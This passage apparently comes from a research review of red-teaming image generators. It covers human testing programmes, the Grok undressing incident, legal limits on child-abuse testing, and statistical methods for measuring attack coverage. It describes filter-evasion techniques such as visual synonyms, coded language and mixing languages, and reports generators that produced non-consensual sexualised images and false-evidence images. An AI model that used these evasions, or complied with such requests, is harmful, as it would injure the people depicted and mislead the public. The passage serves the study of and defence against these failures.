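Most of the adjusted rates are higher than the confirmed rates for nudity, but they are much less certain. For hate and suicide on the two newer products, one person labeled 30 high-scoring pictures per run to estimate Gemini's precision. For hate on GPT-Image-2, that person agreed with Gemini on 60% of the pictures. With so few pictures, the true precision could plausibly be between 42% and 78%, which would put the adjusted rate at about 22% to 40%.

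The ranking of the products also changes with the category. Of the three, DALL·E 3 had the highest confirmed rate for nudity but by far the lowest for self-injury. Part of that difference may come from the language model used to write the attacks, because the team switched from Qwen to GPT-4.1 for self-injury and graphic violence on DALL·E 3 after Qwen produced too few useful attacks.

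## Human red teams and failures seen after release

An automated search can find only the kinds of harm its judge can recognise, so far mostly nudity and violence. People can notice problems that nobody listed in advance. They can also advise a developer not to release a product to everyone yet, a judgement that can't be made from an attack success rate alone.

### The external testers of DALL·E 2

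OpenAI first brought in outside testers for an image generator in February 2022, two months before it began previewing DALL·E 2. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), 23 external researchers took part. One of their main recommendations was to give only trusted users access at first. OpenAI followed it and limited the preview to about 400 staff, board members, and selected academics and artists, none of whom could use it commercially.

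The testers also got past the defences against sexual content by describing something that looks like the prohibited content without naming it. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) call this technique "visual synonyms" in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. OpenAI strengthened the defences before deploying the system.

Other problems came from the training data. Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist* describes examples from OpenAI's documentation in which "CEO" produced only white-looking men in suits and "nurse" produced women. Fixing one harm could also cause another. Vox reports that when OpenAI filtered sexual images out of the training data, DALL·E 2 drew fewer women in general. An attack success rate for nudity would have shown the filter's benefit but not the drop in images of women.

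Testing continued after release. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), users had created over 3 million images by 18 May 2022, and the company had used what it learned from them to improve its text filters. Use on this scale exposes failures that a small team would probably miss. If one image in 100,000 showed a particular fault, 3 million images would contain about 30 examples, but a test of 10,000 images would have about a 90% chance of missing it.

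OpenAI later changed the system to draw a wider range of people when a prompt doesn't specify race or gender. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. If that means 12 times as many users said so, at most about 8% said so before the change, and the share afterwards could be anything from a few per cent to all of them.

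### Adversarial Nibbler

OpenAI used the term "spurious content" for unsafe images from prompts that were not themselves explicit or suggestive, and acknowledged that its early testing had covered little of it. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) set up a public challenge to find more such content. Participants searched by hand for implicit adversarial prompts, which ART and ADVPIE search for automatically.

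The first round ran from July to October 2023. A participant typed a prompt on a website and saw up to 12 images from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, in random order and without the models' names. The website saved every attempt. To submit a harmful image, the participant answered four questions about it:

- What kind of attack did the prompt use?
- What harm does the image show?
- Which group of people, if any, does it target?
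- How would the prompt read if it openly described what is in the image?

Five professional raters from a pool of 14 then checked each submission. The participant earned 0.2 points for every rater who found the prompt safe and the image unsafe. A multiplier raised the scores of participants whose submissions covered a wide range of subjects and failures, much as Hong and colleagues rewarded their language model for novelty.

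In total, 214 people tried about 12,000 different prompts, and 88 of them submitted 1,518 prompt-image pairs. But one participant tried about 7,000 of the prompts and submitted more than a third of the pairs. Quaye and colleagues included only a random sample of this person's work in their analysis, because otherwise the results would have mostly reflected one person's ideas.

The table shows how the submitted prompts worked, according to the participants and to a majority of the raters. Participants and raters could choose more than one answer.

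| Type of attack | Chosen by the participant | Chosen by at least three of five raters |
|---|---|---|
| No deliberate attack | 754 | 342 |
| Sensitive terms, such as a religion or nationality | 360 | 265 |
| Something that looks like prohibited content | 210 | 87 |
| Harmless things that become offensive together | 164 | 1 |
| Coded language or symbols | 147 | 336 |
| Other | 88 | 355 |

For half of the submissions, participants didn't know why the model had failed. Their written comments revealed some types of attack that the organisers had not listed. Models often failed to handle negation, so a prompt that ruled something out could still produce it. Vague phrases exposed the model's biases about who does what. Other attacks worked because the model didn't account for a religion's rules or a culture's history.

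Raters almost never identified combinations of harmless things that are offensive together, probably because recognising one often takes knowledge of the culture it offends. Part of the gap between raters and participants may come from differences in labelling, since raters chose "coded language" more than twice as often as participants did.

Raters and participants also disagreed about harms, especially stereotypes and bias. Participants marked 821 images as sexually explicit and 322 as violent, and at least three raters gave those labels to 769 and 214 images respectively. But participants marked 407 images as stereotypes or bias, and a majority of raters did so for only three images. Keeping only what a majority of raters confirmed would have removed nearly all the stereotypes from the results. Quaye and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in background and experience,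 and note that their raters were probably much less diverse than the participants.

### Human and machine labels in Adversarial Nibbler

Quaye and colleagues compared the raters' labels with those of automatic classifiers, five for prompts and seven for images. A prompt or image counted as unsafe if any classifier flagged it.

| | People and classifiers agreed | Unsafe only according to people | Unsafe only according to classifiers |
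|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 58.7% | 32.8% | 8.6% |
| Images | 86.3% | 9.9% | 3.7% |

The classifiers caught 86% of the images that people considered unsafe but only 31% of the prompts. The rule for combining the human labels widens the gap. Raters could answer "unsure", and a prompt counted as safe only if at least three of the five raters called it safe, so undecided prompts counted as unsafe.

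Quaye and colleagues conclude that people recognise unsafe intentions that classifiers miss. They cite the finding that 87% of the prompts that only people called unsafe had produced an unsafe image, compared with 64% of the prompts that both people and classifiers called safe. But the raters judged each prompt together with its image, and a harmless sentence can look suspicious beside a bloody picture. Asking new raters to judge the prompts alone would show how much of the difference comes from seeing the images.

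The same figures show that true implicit adversarial prompts were hard to find. Only about 470 of the roughly 1,520 labelled submissions (31%) combined a prompt that most raters called safe with an image that counted as unsafe. The other submissions may still reveal faults, but they don't fit the challenge's definition.

None of these numbers estimate how often ordinary users see unsafe images, because the participants were trying to make the models fail. Many of these volunteers were drawn by a leaderboard and the chance to publish at a workshop. Website statistics suggest that more than half were in North America and hardly any in Africa. Quaye and colleagues decline to rank the five models, partly because the companies could change their filters during the challenge.

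### Local knowledge in Ghana, Nigeria and India

*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with students at four universities, one in Ghana, one in Nigeria and two in India. The interface and questions were the same, but the students also received AI safety workshops, weekly feedback and payment. Teaching staff checked the submissions. More than 500 students submitted 26,139 prompt-image pairs, about 17 times as many as in Nibbler's first round. Only 83 prompts also appeared in the Nibbler data.

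A classifier trained on nudity and violence would not detect many of the failures. A prompt for the Hindu festival of Diwali produced scenes from Holi, a different festival. When a student in Ghana asked for a surgeon from the Ewe people performing heart surgery, the model drew a white man operating on a sheep, apparently because "ewe" is the English word for a female sheep. Other pictures showed poverty and dirt that were not in the prompt, even in scenes of well-off people.

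Students also reported pictures that break local customs or show bad omens, such as an African man waving with his left hand. It isn't clear that these pictures are unsafe or that a model should refuse to draw them, and Rastogi and colleagues leave open how developers should respond. A picture that gets a festival wrong is partly a failure of quality, and a count that includes such pictures can't be compared with a count of nude images.

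At least one reference to culture appeared in 58% of the local students' prompts, compared with 74% in the Nibbler data. The students' references covered more subjects, including food, places, rituals and social relations, while Nibbler's were more often about art.

The students could also mix languages within a prompt, as many of them do in everyday speech. To test whether this gets prompts past filters, Rastogi and colleagues translated the mixed prompts fully into English and ran both versions through two classifiers.

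| Classifier | Flagged only in English | Flagged only in the mixed version | Flagged in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 2.13% | 1.57% | 3.33% |
| Perspective API | 5.27% | 4.97% | 15.66% |

Of the prompts that ShieldGemma flagged in English, 39% passed in the mixed-language version, as did 25% of those that Perspective API flagged. Rastogi and colleagues take this as evidence that mixing languages can circumvent filters, and an attacker who tries both versions would benefit. But nearly as many prompts passed in English and were flagged in the mixed version. For example, a classifier flagged a request for a man holding a rope only when the word for "rope" was not in English. The classifiers therefore seem to judge mixed-language prompts inconsistently more than they consistently miss unsafe ones, and they will refuse some honest users' harmless requests.

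The participants were all students, and so younger and better educated than most people around them. Rastogi and colleagues used a language model to group the students' comments by theme, so they may have missed some themes. The work was also hard on some students. In Punjab, where the project paid for a counsellor, about 39% of the students used the service.

Because people are slow and expensive, some researchers have them write the first prompts and then use a program to produce variations. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) describes Seed2Harvest, which expands a culturally diverse set of human prompts this way. It reports that the variations had average success rates comparable to those of the originals, at 31% under NudeNet, 36% under a Stable Diffusion safety classifier and 12% under Q16. These classifiers detect the usual harms, so the rates don't measure whether the variations still cause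 the kind of cultural failure that only people noticed.

### What developers disclose

Developers can test a system in ways that outsiders can't. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI may give testers an early model without safeguards, a version with some of them, or the finished product. Testing an early model shows what the system could do if its safeguards failed, though later changes may make the findings obsolete. Testing the finished product shows what users will experience, but if it happens after release, users may run into the failures first.

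The company developing a model chooses which risks to look for and recruits testers accordingly. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI prioritized misinformation and bias in how images represent people. Testers usually record each prompt and output, the type of problem and its severity. The company can then turn their findings into automatic tests to run on later versions.

Companies publish some of their red-teaming in system cards, documents that describe a product's risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) covers external expert testing, evaluations of the main risks, and measures to reduce them. For the image generator in GPT-4o, OpenAI (2025) used prompts from manual testing by vetted outsiders, automated red-teaming, and offline tests based on real-world scenarios. Combining these makes sense because outsiders can find new problems, automation can produce many variations, and real-world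 scenarios come closer to ordinary use.

These products have since been replaced. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public documentation up to 1 October 2026 for newer models, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5, Google's Nano Banana family and xAI's Grok Imagine Image 2.0. OpenAI describes its guardrails and the hidden marks that identify its images, Google embeds a watermark, and xAI has added an identifier to help trace abuse by API customers. These descriptions don't show how often the safeguards fail. Wu and colleagues conclude that the companies' documents can be used to compare features, but comparing safety would require shared tests.

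Even if every company published a failure rate, the rates would not be comparable, because each would depend on the company's own prompts, rules and judges. Companies also decide which findings to release. They have a good reason to withhold working attacks, but they can also leave out embarrassing results.

Outside researchers can give every product the same test. In *False Claims, Credible Images*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four commercial generators to present false claims as convincing evidence, such as a newspaper page or an official notice. An automatic evaluator judged that the requests succeeded 77.0% of the time on GPT-Image-2, 55.8% on Nano Banana 2, 89.4% on Grok's image generator and 73.2% on ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Flash. When asked directly, GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 identified every claim as false, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain their failures. These results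 rank the generators only on misinformation.

### Grok and sexualised pictures of real people

The best-known failure after release began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X started asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real people so that they appeared undressed or in revealing clothes. The people targeted were mostly women and had not agreed to this. The users needed no sophisticated attack, and their requests and the resulting pictures were often public.

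In early January 2026, X limited Grok's image tools on its platform to paying subscribers. In mid-January, it announced that Grok's account on the platform would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, and the European Commission opened investigations that month.

Wu and colleagues report that Canada's Privacy Commissioner found on 11 June that X Corp. and xAI, the company behind Grok, had not obtained valid consent to collect, use and disclose people's personal information for sexualised deepfakes. Both companies promised quarterly reports and annual audits by an independent third party. The Commissioner noted the additional safeguards they described but reserved judgement on whether these would work.

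The Commissioner's report cites one press estimate of about 1.8 million sexualised images since 29 December and another of more than 6,000 an hour by 8 January. At 6,000 an hour, 1.8 million images would take twelve and a half days to produce, so the estimates are roughly compatible, but both could still be wrong. The Commissioner declined to determine an exact number.

Any such total depends on what counts as sexualised. A swimsuit picture of someone who never posed for it may count, though NudeNet might not flag it. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of requests that Grok refused. For most incidents, the rate is even harder to estimate, because the public sees only the images that someone posts and someone else reports. Wu and colleagues warn that case reports don't measure how often an incident occurs and often don't identify the generator.

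Whether red-teaming could have prevented this depends on the kind of failure. A red team checks a system's behaviour against a rule, so it finds a weakness when a clever prompt produces an image the rule prohibits. If the system allows the image, the team has no safeguard to get around.

Much of the evidence suggests that xAI permitted this behaviour, or at least did not try to prevent it. Users got the pictures with plain requests, thousands of times an hour. In 2025 xAI had already released a "spicy" mode for sexual content in its image and video generator, and the first restriction in January left the tools available to paying users. However, xAI's usage policy did prohibit pornographic depictions of real people. Some of the images therefore broke a rule that the system failed to enforce, though a picture of a real person in a bikini may not have broken any rule.

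A tester could have found within minutes that Grok complied with such requests, but only the company could decide to stop Grok from complying. Testers can advise on such decisions, as the DALL·E 2 team did when it recommended a limited release.

The standard automated tests would have been poorly suited to this problem because P4D, ICER and RISE all start from text, while these users started from a photograph of a particular person. A judge that sees only the finished picture also can't determine whether the person is real or has consented. A suitable test would use photographs of consenting adult volunteers and check whether the system refuses to sexualise them.

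In July 2026, Google launched an experimental image generator in Google Earth and withdrew it within a day. Wu and colleagues explain that misleading reconstructions made with the tool had spread, and that people associate Google Earth with real satellite pictures. Testers who examined the generator outside Google Earth might have found nothing wrong with the same images.

### Legal limits on testing for sexual images of children

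In many countries, it is illegal to use the usual red-teaming method to test for sexual images of children. In the UK, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it a crime to make an indecent photograph of a child, and since 1994 the law has also covered computer-made images that look like photographs. A tester who got a model to produce such an image could therefore commit this offence while trying to help prevent it. The exceptions are narrow and mainly concern criminal investigations.

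In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material. Testers without authorisation would still face the existing law.

Without authorisation, developers have to test indirectly. They can disconnect the image generator and check whether the prompt filter refuses prohibited requests. They can also compare the training images with digital fingerprints of known illegal material, although this misses images that nobody has catalogued.

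Another approach is to test separately whether a model can draw adult nudity and whether it can draw ordinary pictures of children. A model that can do both may be able to combine them, even if its training data contained no illegal images. Developers can reduce this risk by removing one of the two abilities, usually adult nudity. Attacks on concept erasure are also relevant, because if the removal only appears to have worked, the model may still be able to combine the two.

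Testers can check output filters in a similar way, for example by running ordinary, lawful photographs of children through Stable Diffusion 1.4's filter to see whether they trigger its stricter thresholds. This shows whether the filter detects a child, but not whether it would then block an illegal image or how often the complete system would produce one.

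## Estimating how much of the unsafe output has been found

Suppose two teams each make 1,000 attempts against the same image generator. The first team succeeds 500 times, always using the same trick to produce nude portraits. The second succeeds only 60 times but produces 12 kinds of unsafe image. The first team has a much higher success rate, but a developer who fixed everything that team found would fix only one fault.

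Testers can therefore have a high success rate but low coverage. Nobody can list every possible prompt, so testers can only measure coverage against a description of the range they meant to examine.

### Stating the range

A useful description has several dimensions:

- **Harm categories.** Stable Diffusion's original output filter ignored violence, which a test limited to nudity would never have revealed.
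- **Attack strategies.** A filter that stops gibberish may let a fluent description through.
- **Languages.** The students in Ghana, Nigeria and India showed that a classifier can flag a request in one language and pass the same request in another.
- **Input types.** The users who undressed people with Grok started from photographs, so a test that used only text would have missed them.
- **Random seeds.** The same prompt can produce a safe picture with one seed and an unsafe one with another.

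Ten harm categories, seven strategies, five languages and two input types give 700 combinations, and generating 100 images for each would produce 70,000 images. A tester can instead cover every pair of values, such as each category with each language. This takes at least 70 prompts rather than 700, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when three particular values are combined.

A search that covers every category on a list can still miss harms the list omits. I2P's seven categories describe offensive or disturbing pictures, so they don't include forged certificates. Newer benchmarks such as T2ISafety and T2I-RiskyPrompt have longer lists, which Ye and colleagues describe as covering toxicity, fairness and privacy, among other things. Two benchmarks from 2026 go further and classify images by how people could use them or what claims they convey.

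*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies what it calls functional visual harm, which is harm that an image makes possible even if nothing in it looks shocking, such as a clear diagram of a dangerous procedure. It classifies these images by function and by risk domain. The five functions are helping someone carry out a harmful act, fabricating evidence, imitating a digital interface, imitating an authority, and packaging harmful content to persuade. The ten risk domains range from physical violence and medical misinformation to fraud and sexual exploitation.

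GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, proposed scenarios to fill gaps in this grid of 50 combinations and turned the scenarios into prompts. Five people reviewed each of the 750 candidate prompts, and 669 passed. The 11 image generators tested refused an average of 2.45% of these prompts. GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38%. Three language models scored how fully each image realised the intended harm, and the average was 4.46 out of 5.

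Across the 11 models, those that followed prompts better also scored higher for harm, with a rank correlation of 0.96. This is partly because every prompt asked for something harmful, so an image that followed the prompt would usually realise the harm. Even so, a model that is safe only because it follows prompts poorly will lose that safety as it improves.

EpiReal-Bench, the false-claims test by Ye and colleagues, contains 1,000 claims on ten subjects, such as elections and health. Each claim appears in ten formats, for a total of 10,000 prompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which GPT-5.4 judged that the image fully conveyed the claim.

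| Format | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana 2 | Grok's generator | Seedream 5.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper page | 92.3 | 32.5 | 94.0 | 63.6 |
| Social media post | 93.9 | 68.4 | 94.7 | 91.9 |
| Public notice | 84.6 | 88.8 | 92.3 | 89.5 |
| Documentary photograph | 23.9 | 17.5 | 74.6 | 23.0 |
| All ten formats | 77.0 | 55.8 | 89.4 | 73.2 |
| All ten, after a prompt search | 97.0 | 96.5 | 98.2 | 97.2 |

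A tester who tried only newspaper pages would have thought Nano Banana 2 far safer than a tester who tried only public notices would have. Ye and colleagues attribute the low figures for documentary photographs to stronger safeguards. The figures could also be low because the strict rule for success requires an image to state the claim completely, and a photograph has little room for text. Documentary photographs from GPT-Image-2 averaged 3.99 out of 5, so many of them did convey much of the claim.

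The search in the last row rewrites each prompt for up to ten rounds, using the evaluator's scores as feedback. It raised the rate for documentary photographs to at least 95% on every model. Some of that gain may come from exploiting the evaluator's mistakes, since the same kinds of score guided the search and measured its success.

These two benchmarks also show why coverage figures from different tests aren't comparable. Most of the hundred combinations in EpiReal-Bench would fit in a single domain of FVH-Bench, "disinformation and public deception". A test could therefore cover all of EpiReal-Bench's grid but only a small part of FVH-Bench's.

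### Filled cells of a grid

Once testers have a grid, they can count the cells in which they have found a failure. Quality-diversity search builds this count into the attack. It looks for a good solution in every cell instead of one best solution overall. A common version, MAP-Elites, works like this:

1. The software picks a stored attack and changes it.
2. It tests the new attack and determines which cell it belongs to.
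3. If the cell is empty, the new attack goes in. If the cell is occupied, the better of the two attacks stays.

A strong attack can therefore replace only attacks of its own kind, whereas in FLIRT one successful scene could push every other kind out of the list. Rainbow Teaming applied the idea to prompts for language models, keeping a varied population of attacks and improving it by mutation and selection.

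*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid to train the models that write the attacks. One side of the grid has the 14 risk categories of a safety classifier, and the other has attack styles such as role play and slang. Training rewards an attacker for producing the category and style it was asked for. A grid of past attacks supplies the training data, so rare kinds of attack stay available for replay. The method, QDRT, also trains several specialised attackers instead of one.

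Wang and colleagues report behaviour coverage, which is the share of cells filled, and the QD-score, which is the sum of the best attack scores in all the cells. Twelve cells with best scores of 0.6 therefore give a higher QD-score (7.2) than three cells with best scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 (2.4). QDRT improved coverage by 27.63% and the QD-score by 25.97% over earlier training methods. The targets were language models, but the same grid could hold attacks on image generators.

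A coarse grid can make a narrow test look complete. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, define coverage as the share of threat categories with at least one detection:

$$C=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf 1\Big[\max_{p}V_j(p)>\tau_j\Big]$$

Here $V_j(p)$ is the score of prompt $p$ in category $j$, $\tau_j$ is the threshold for that category, and there are $k=6$ categories. The search found 47 vulnerabilities in a language model and covered all six categories. The formula would give the same coverage if 42 of the 47 were in one category and each of the other five categories had one.

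The formula also doesn't separate how thoroughly someone tested from how weak the target was. A perfectly safe model would have zero coverage after any amount of testing. A cell with no failures may be safe, or the tester may have tried it only twice, so a report needs to give the number of attempts and failures in every cell.

False alarms cause the opposite error, making too many cells look filled. With a false-alarm rate of 3% per image, 100 safe images in a cell have a 95% chance of producing at least one alarm. If one alarm is enough to fill a cell, a long enough test will fill the whole grid, even for a generator that never produces an unsafe image. A person should therefore confirm at least one failure in each cell before the cell counts as filled.

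### Distance between prompts

Testers who don't want to define categories can measure how far apart the prompts are. The usual measure is one minus the cosine similarity of two prompts' embeddings, averaged over all pairs. Hong and colleagues used similarities of this kind in their novelty rewards.

The measure needs no labelling, but Wang and colleagues object that variety in embeddings need not mean variety in attack style or risk category. The ICER experiments support this. P4D's prompts keep the varied subjects of the I2P prompts they modify, but nearly all of them use the same technique of inserting odd tokens. Chin and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.296 between P4D's prompts and 0.341 between ICER's, so P4D's look slightly more varied by this measure.

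Chin and colleagues compare each method with the original prompts, whose average similarity is 0.305. They don't treat a greater distance as better, because they argue that a targeted attack should stay close to what the prompts describe without repeating one scene. Ring-A-Bell is the least varied by this standard, at 0.489. The comparison shows whether an attack has kept the variety of its starting prompts, but it doesn't measure coverage of subjects those prompts never included.

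Prompt length can also affect the measured distance. In a study of attacks on language models, discussed below, short attacks were about 0.25 apart on average before any training, while long ones were about 0.20 apart. A method that writes longer prompts may therefore appear less varied even if its ideas are just as different.

### The effective number of strategies

Another approach is to label the strategy behind each successful attack and count the strategies. A plain count gives a strategy used once the same weight as one used a hundred times. The effective number of strategies corrects for this by using the share $p_i$ of successes that each strategy accounts for:

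$$N_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares. Five strategies with equal shares of 20% give exactly 5. If one strategy has 80% and the other four have 5% each, the entropy is

$$-0.8\ln 0.8-4\times 0.05\ln 0.05\approx 0.178+0.599=0.777$$

and $e^{0.777}$ is about 2.2. The attacks are as varied as if they were spread evenly over slightly more than two strategies.

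Chin and colleagues used this idea to test whether ICER finds new strategies or only rewrites its early successes. They report 5.41 effective strategies with replay and 1.61 with fixed exemplars. The table compares their published figures with values calculated by applying the entropy formula to their listed counts.

| Attack | Successes per strategy | Published | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
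| P4D | 130, 69, 4, 3 | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 93, 2, 1 | 2.56 | 1.17 |
| FLIRT | 99, 71, 6, 1, 1 | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| ICER, fixed exemplars | 124, 28 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| ICER, with replay | 58, 46, 29, 12, 11, 10, 9 | 5.41 | 5.41 |

Four of the five figures match, including both for ICER. The one for Ring-A-Bell does not, and the paper reports five strategies for it although the list contains only three. The published figure may come from an earlier version of the labels.

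The labels are more doubtful than the arithmetic. Llama-3-70B, a language model, compared each failed prompt with the version that worked and named the strategy that made the difference. Chin and colleagues then dropped any label with fewer than three cases and had the model relabel everything using the shorter list. They do not describe any human check of the labels.

ICER's three most common labels all involve presenting the scene as art, and Chin and colleagues call them sub-variants of one concept. Counting them as one strategy lowers ICER's effective number from 5.41 to about 2.4, and merging FLIRT's two art labels lowers its figure to about 2.1. ICER's large lead over FLIRT therefore depends on how finely the language model divided one family of attacks. ICER with replay still scores higher than ICER without it, at 2.4 against 1.6. The two versions had similar numbers of labelled attacks,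 175 and 152, so sample size explains little of that difference.

Labelling mistakes can also make attacks look more varied than they are. Suppose every attack uses the same strategy, but the labeller gets 20% of them wrong and spreads the mistakes evenly over four other labels. The correct label then has 80% of the attacks and the other four have 5% each, so the effective number is again 2.2. A better test would mix the attacks from all the methods, hide which method wrote each one, and have two people label them from a single list. Their kappa would show whether the categories are clear enough to count.

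### How many seeds to try

Testers can do exact arithmetic on seeds, because software can draw them at random. If a prompt produces an unsafe image with probability $p$, the chance of at least one unsafe image in $m$ draws is

$$1-(1-p)^m$$

If a prompt produces an unsafe image 2% of the time, a tester who generates three images has a 6% chance of seeing at least one unsafe image. With 100 images the chance is 87%, and reaching 95% takes 149 images. Testing with three images per prompt, as was done for P4D and ICER, will therefore miss most prompts that rarely produce unsafe images.

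Generating more images per prompt also helps show whether failures are spread across many prompts or concentrated in a few. Suppose 2% of the images from 1,000 prompts are unsafe. Every prompt might fail 2% of the time, or 20 prompts might always fail and the rest never do. With three images per prompt, the tester would expect to find about 59 failing prompts in the first case and 20 in the second. With a hundred images per prompt, the tester would expect about 867 and 20. The developer could block 20 bad prompts, but would need to change the model or its output filter to address a small risk on every prompt.

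When Chin and colleagues generated five images from each successful prompt, prompts from the older attacks usually produced one or two harmful images. A larger share of ICER's prompts produced three or more. So two attacks with the same success rate can differ a good deal in how reliably their prompts produce harmful images.

More images also produce more false alarms, as in a grid, so people need to check the flagged images. The formula assumes that new seeds are available. If a service hides its seeds, the tester has to trust that each request gets a new one.

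### Failures that have not appeared yet

Testing can support a limit on the failure rate even if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a tester runs $n$ independent tests and none fails. If the true failure rate were $p$, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

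After 300 tests without a failure, the bound is 1%. The rule is useful wherever a paper reports a count of zero. For example, Zhu and colleagues built a detector for functional harm that caught up to 90.8% of harmful images with no false alarms on 200 harmless ones, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

The bound for each category gets weaker when testers divide their tests among categories. Three hundred tests spread evenly over ten categories give a bound of 1% for that mix of requests, but about 10% for each category. These bounds assume that the judge catches every failure. If the judge catches 70%, the bound for the mix becomes $3/(0.7n)$, or 1.4% for 300 tests.

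A different question is whether the failures already found include all the kinds there are. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. The Good-Turing estimate uses the types seen exactly once. If $n$ successes include $f_1$ such types, the chance that the next success will be of a new type is roughly

$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

To see why, we can set aside each success in turn and check whether its type appears among the others. It is missing only when that type was seen exactly once, so a share $f_1/n$ of the successes would have been new. The next success should be much like the ones already collected, so the chance that it is a new type is also about $f_1/n$.

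Suppose a tester has 100 successes: 60 of one type, 25 of another, 9 of a third and six types seen once each. The estimated chance that the next success will be of a new type is 6%. The number of missing types is still unknown, since there might be one that turns up fairly often or hundreds that hardly ever do.

The estimated chance of finding a new type depends on how the tester defines a type. If every new wording counts as a type, nearly all types appear once and the estimate is close to 100%. If the only types are "nudity" and "violence", it soon falls to zero. Rules for cleaning up labels can also invalidate the estimate. In the ICER study, no strategy with replay has fewer than nine cases, so the formula gives a zero chance of finding another. But Chin and colleagues dropped labels with fewer than three cases, which removed any types seen only once, and the formula is based on the number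 of those types.

### Searches that choose their own tests

Both estimates require independent tests drawn in the same way as the future cases being estimated. Methods such as ICER and RISE violate this requirement by design, because they use each result to choose the next attempt.

The first problem is that the attempts may not be independent. Suppose 300 failed attempts are ten variations on each of 30 scenarios. If the variations nearly always succeed or fail together, the tester has run closer to 30 independent tests, and the bound rises from 1% to about 10%.

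When successes aren't independent, the Good-Turing estimate can fall without the search finding anything new. Suppose 20 successes from independent prompts include ten types, six of them seen once. The estimated chance that the next success will be a new type is 6 out of 20, or 30%. The search then copies its best attack and gets 80 more successes of a type it had already found more than once. The estimate drops to 6 out of 100, or 6%, though the tester has learned nothing about the missing types. This search will probably keep repeating itself, as the low estimate implies, but a different search might still find many new types.

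The extended runs by Chin and colleagues raise a similar problem. They stopped ICER and FLIRT once 300 iterations in a row had brought no new success. The 3/n rule doesn't justify putting the chance of another success below 1% per iteration here, because they waited for a run of 300 failures instead of fixing the number of iterations in advance. If every iteration had a 1% chance of success, a gap of 300 would follow about 5% of successes, and the search would stop after about 19 more successes on average with the chance still at 1%.

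The extended runs also broke many prompts that the standard 2,000 iterations had missed. On ESD, ICER broke 284 of the 466 nudity prompts (60.94%), compared with about 227 in the standard runs. On AdvUnlearn, it broke 127, compared with about 82. The standard runs had therefore missed at least 20% of the breakable prompts on ESD and 35% on AdvUnlearn. These are minimums because another attack might break some of the prompts that ICER did not.

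The remaining problem is that attacks don't resemble ordinary use. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, separate the two goals mathematically. Let $f(x)$ be the severity of the failure on input $x$, and let $p(x)$ be how often that input occurs in the test distribution. Estimating performance means finding

$$S=\int f(x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

while searching for failures means finding the inputs in

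$$X_\lambda=\{x: f(x)\ge\lambda\}$$

where $\lambda$ is the severity that counts as a failure. The set $X_\lambda$ doesn't depend on how often anyone enters those inputs, so finding many members of it gives no estimate of $S$.

Suppose 1% of real requests belong to a risky category that fails 30% of the time, and all other requests fail 0.1% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.4%. A tester who spends 80% of attempts on the risky category will see 24% of all attempts fail. If the tester picked requests at random within each group and knows how common each group is, weighting the two groups' failure rates by 1% and 99% recovers the overall rate of 0.4%. An adaptive search doesn't pick requests at random within a group, so this weighting can't correct its results.

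Huang and colleagues partly avoid this problem with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of $f$ that uses earlier systems' results on an input to predict how a new system will do on it. To estimate $S$, the software chooses the inputs that will most reduce its uncertainty, regardless of whether previous inputs failed. To find failures, it prioritises inputs with high predicted severity or high uncertainty. A language model then writes new inputs, choosing a topic before a specific test so that it doesn't keep producing variations on one failure.

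ProEval needed 8 to 65 times fewer samples than other methods to estimate performance to within one percentage point on its benchmarks of reasoning, safety and classification. The estimate relies on the new system resembling the old ones, and the software gives no estimate if it finds fewer than three similar systems. An image generator with a new kind of filter may not closely resemble any of the old systems, in which case a random sample is safer.

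### Whether replay widens or narrows a search

ICER's results suggest that replay can widen a search. Even with the art labels merged, ICER used a larger number of effective strategies with replay than with fixed exemplars, and it kept breaking new prompts for thousands of iterations. Its prompts also didn't become much more alike during the run, as their similarity to the stored examples changed by less than 0.01 on most safeguards and rose from 0.393 to 0.410 on Receler.

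Evidence of narrowing comes from FLIRT, whose runs sometimes repeated a few dozen prompts hundreds of times, and from an experiment with text models. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14-billion-parameter language model to attack a smaller one. Training rewarded the attacker for each success but not for variety, while the defender learned to refuse the attacks that had worked. Unlike ICER, this method changes the attacker's weights.

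After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Tava measured the average embedding distance $d_b$ between the attacks for the same request $b$ and compared it with the distance before training:

$$\text{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

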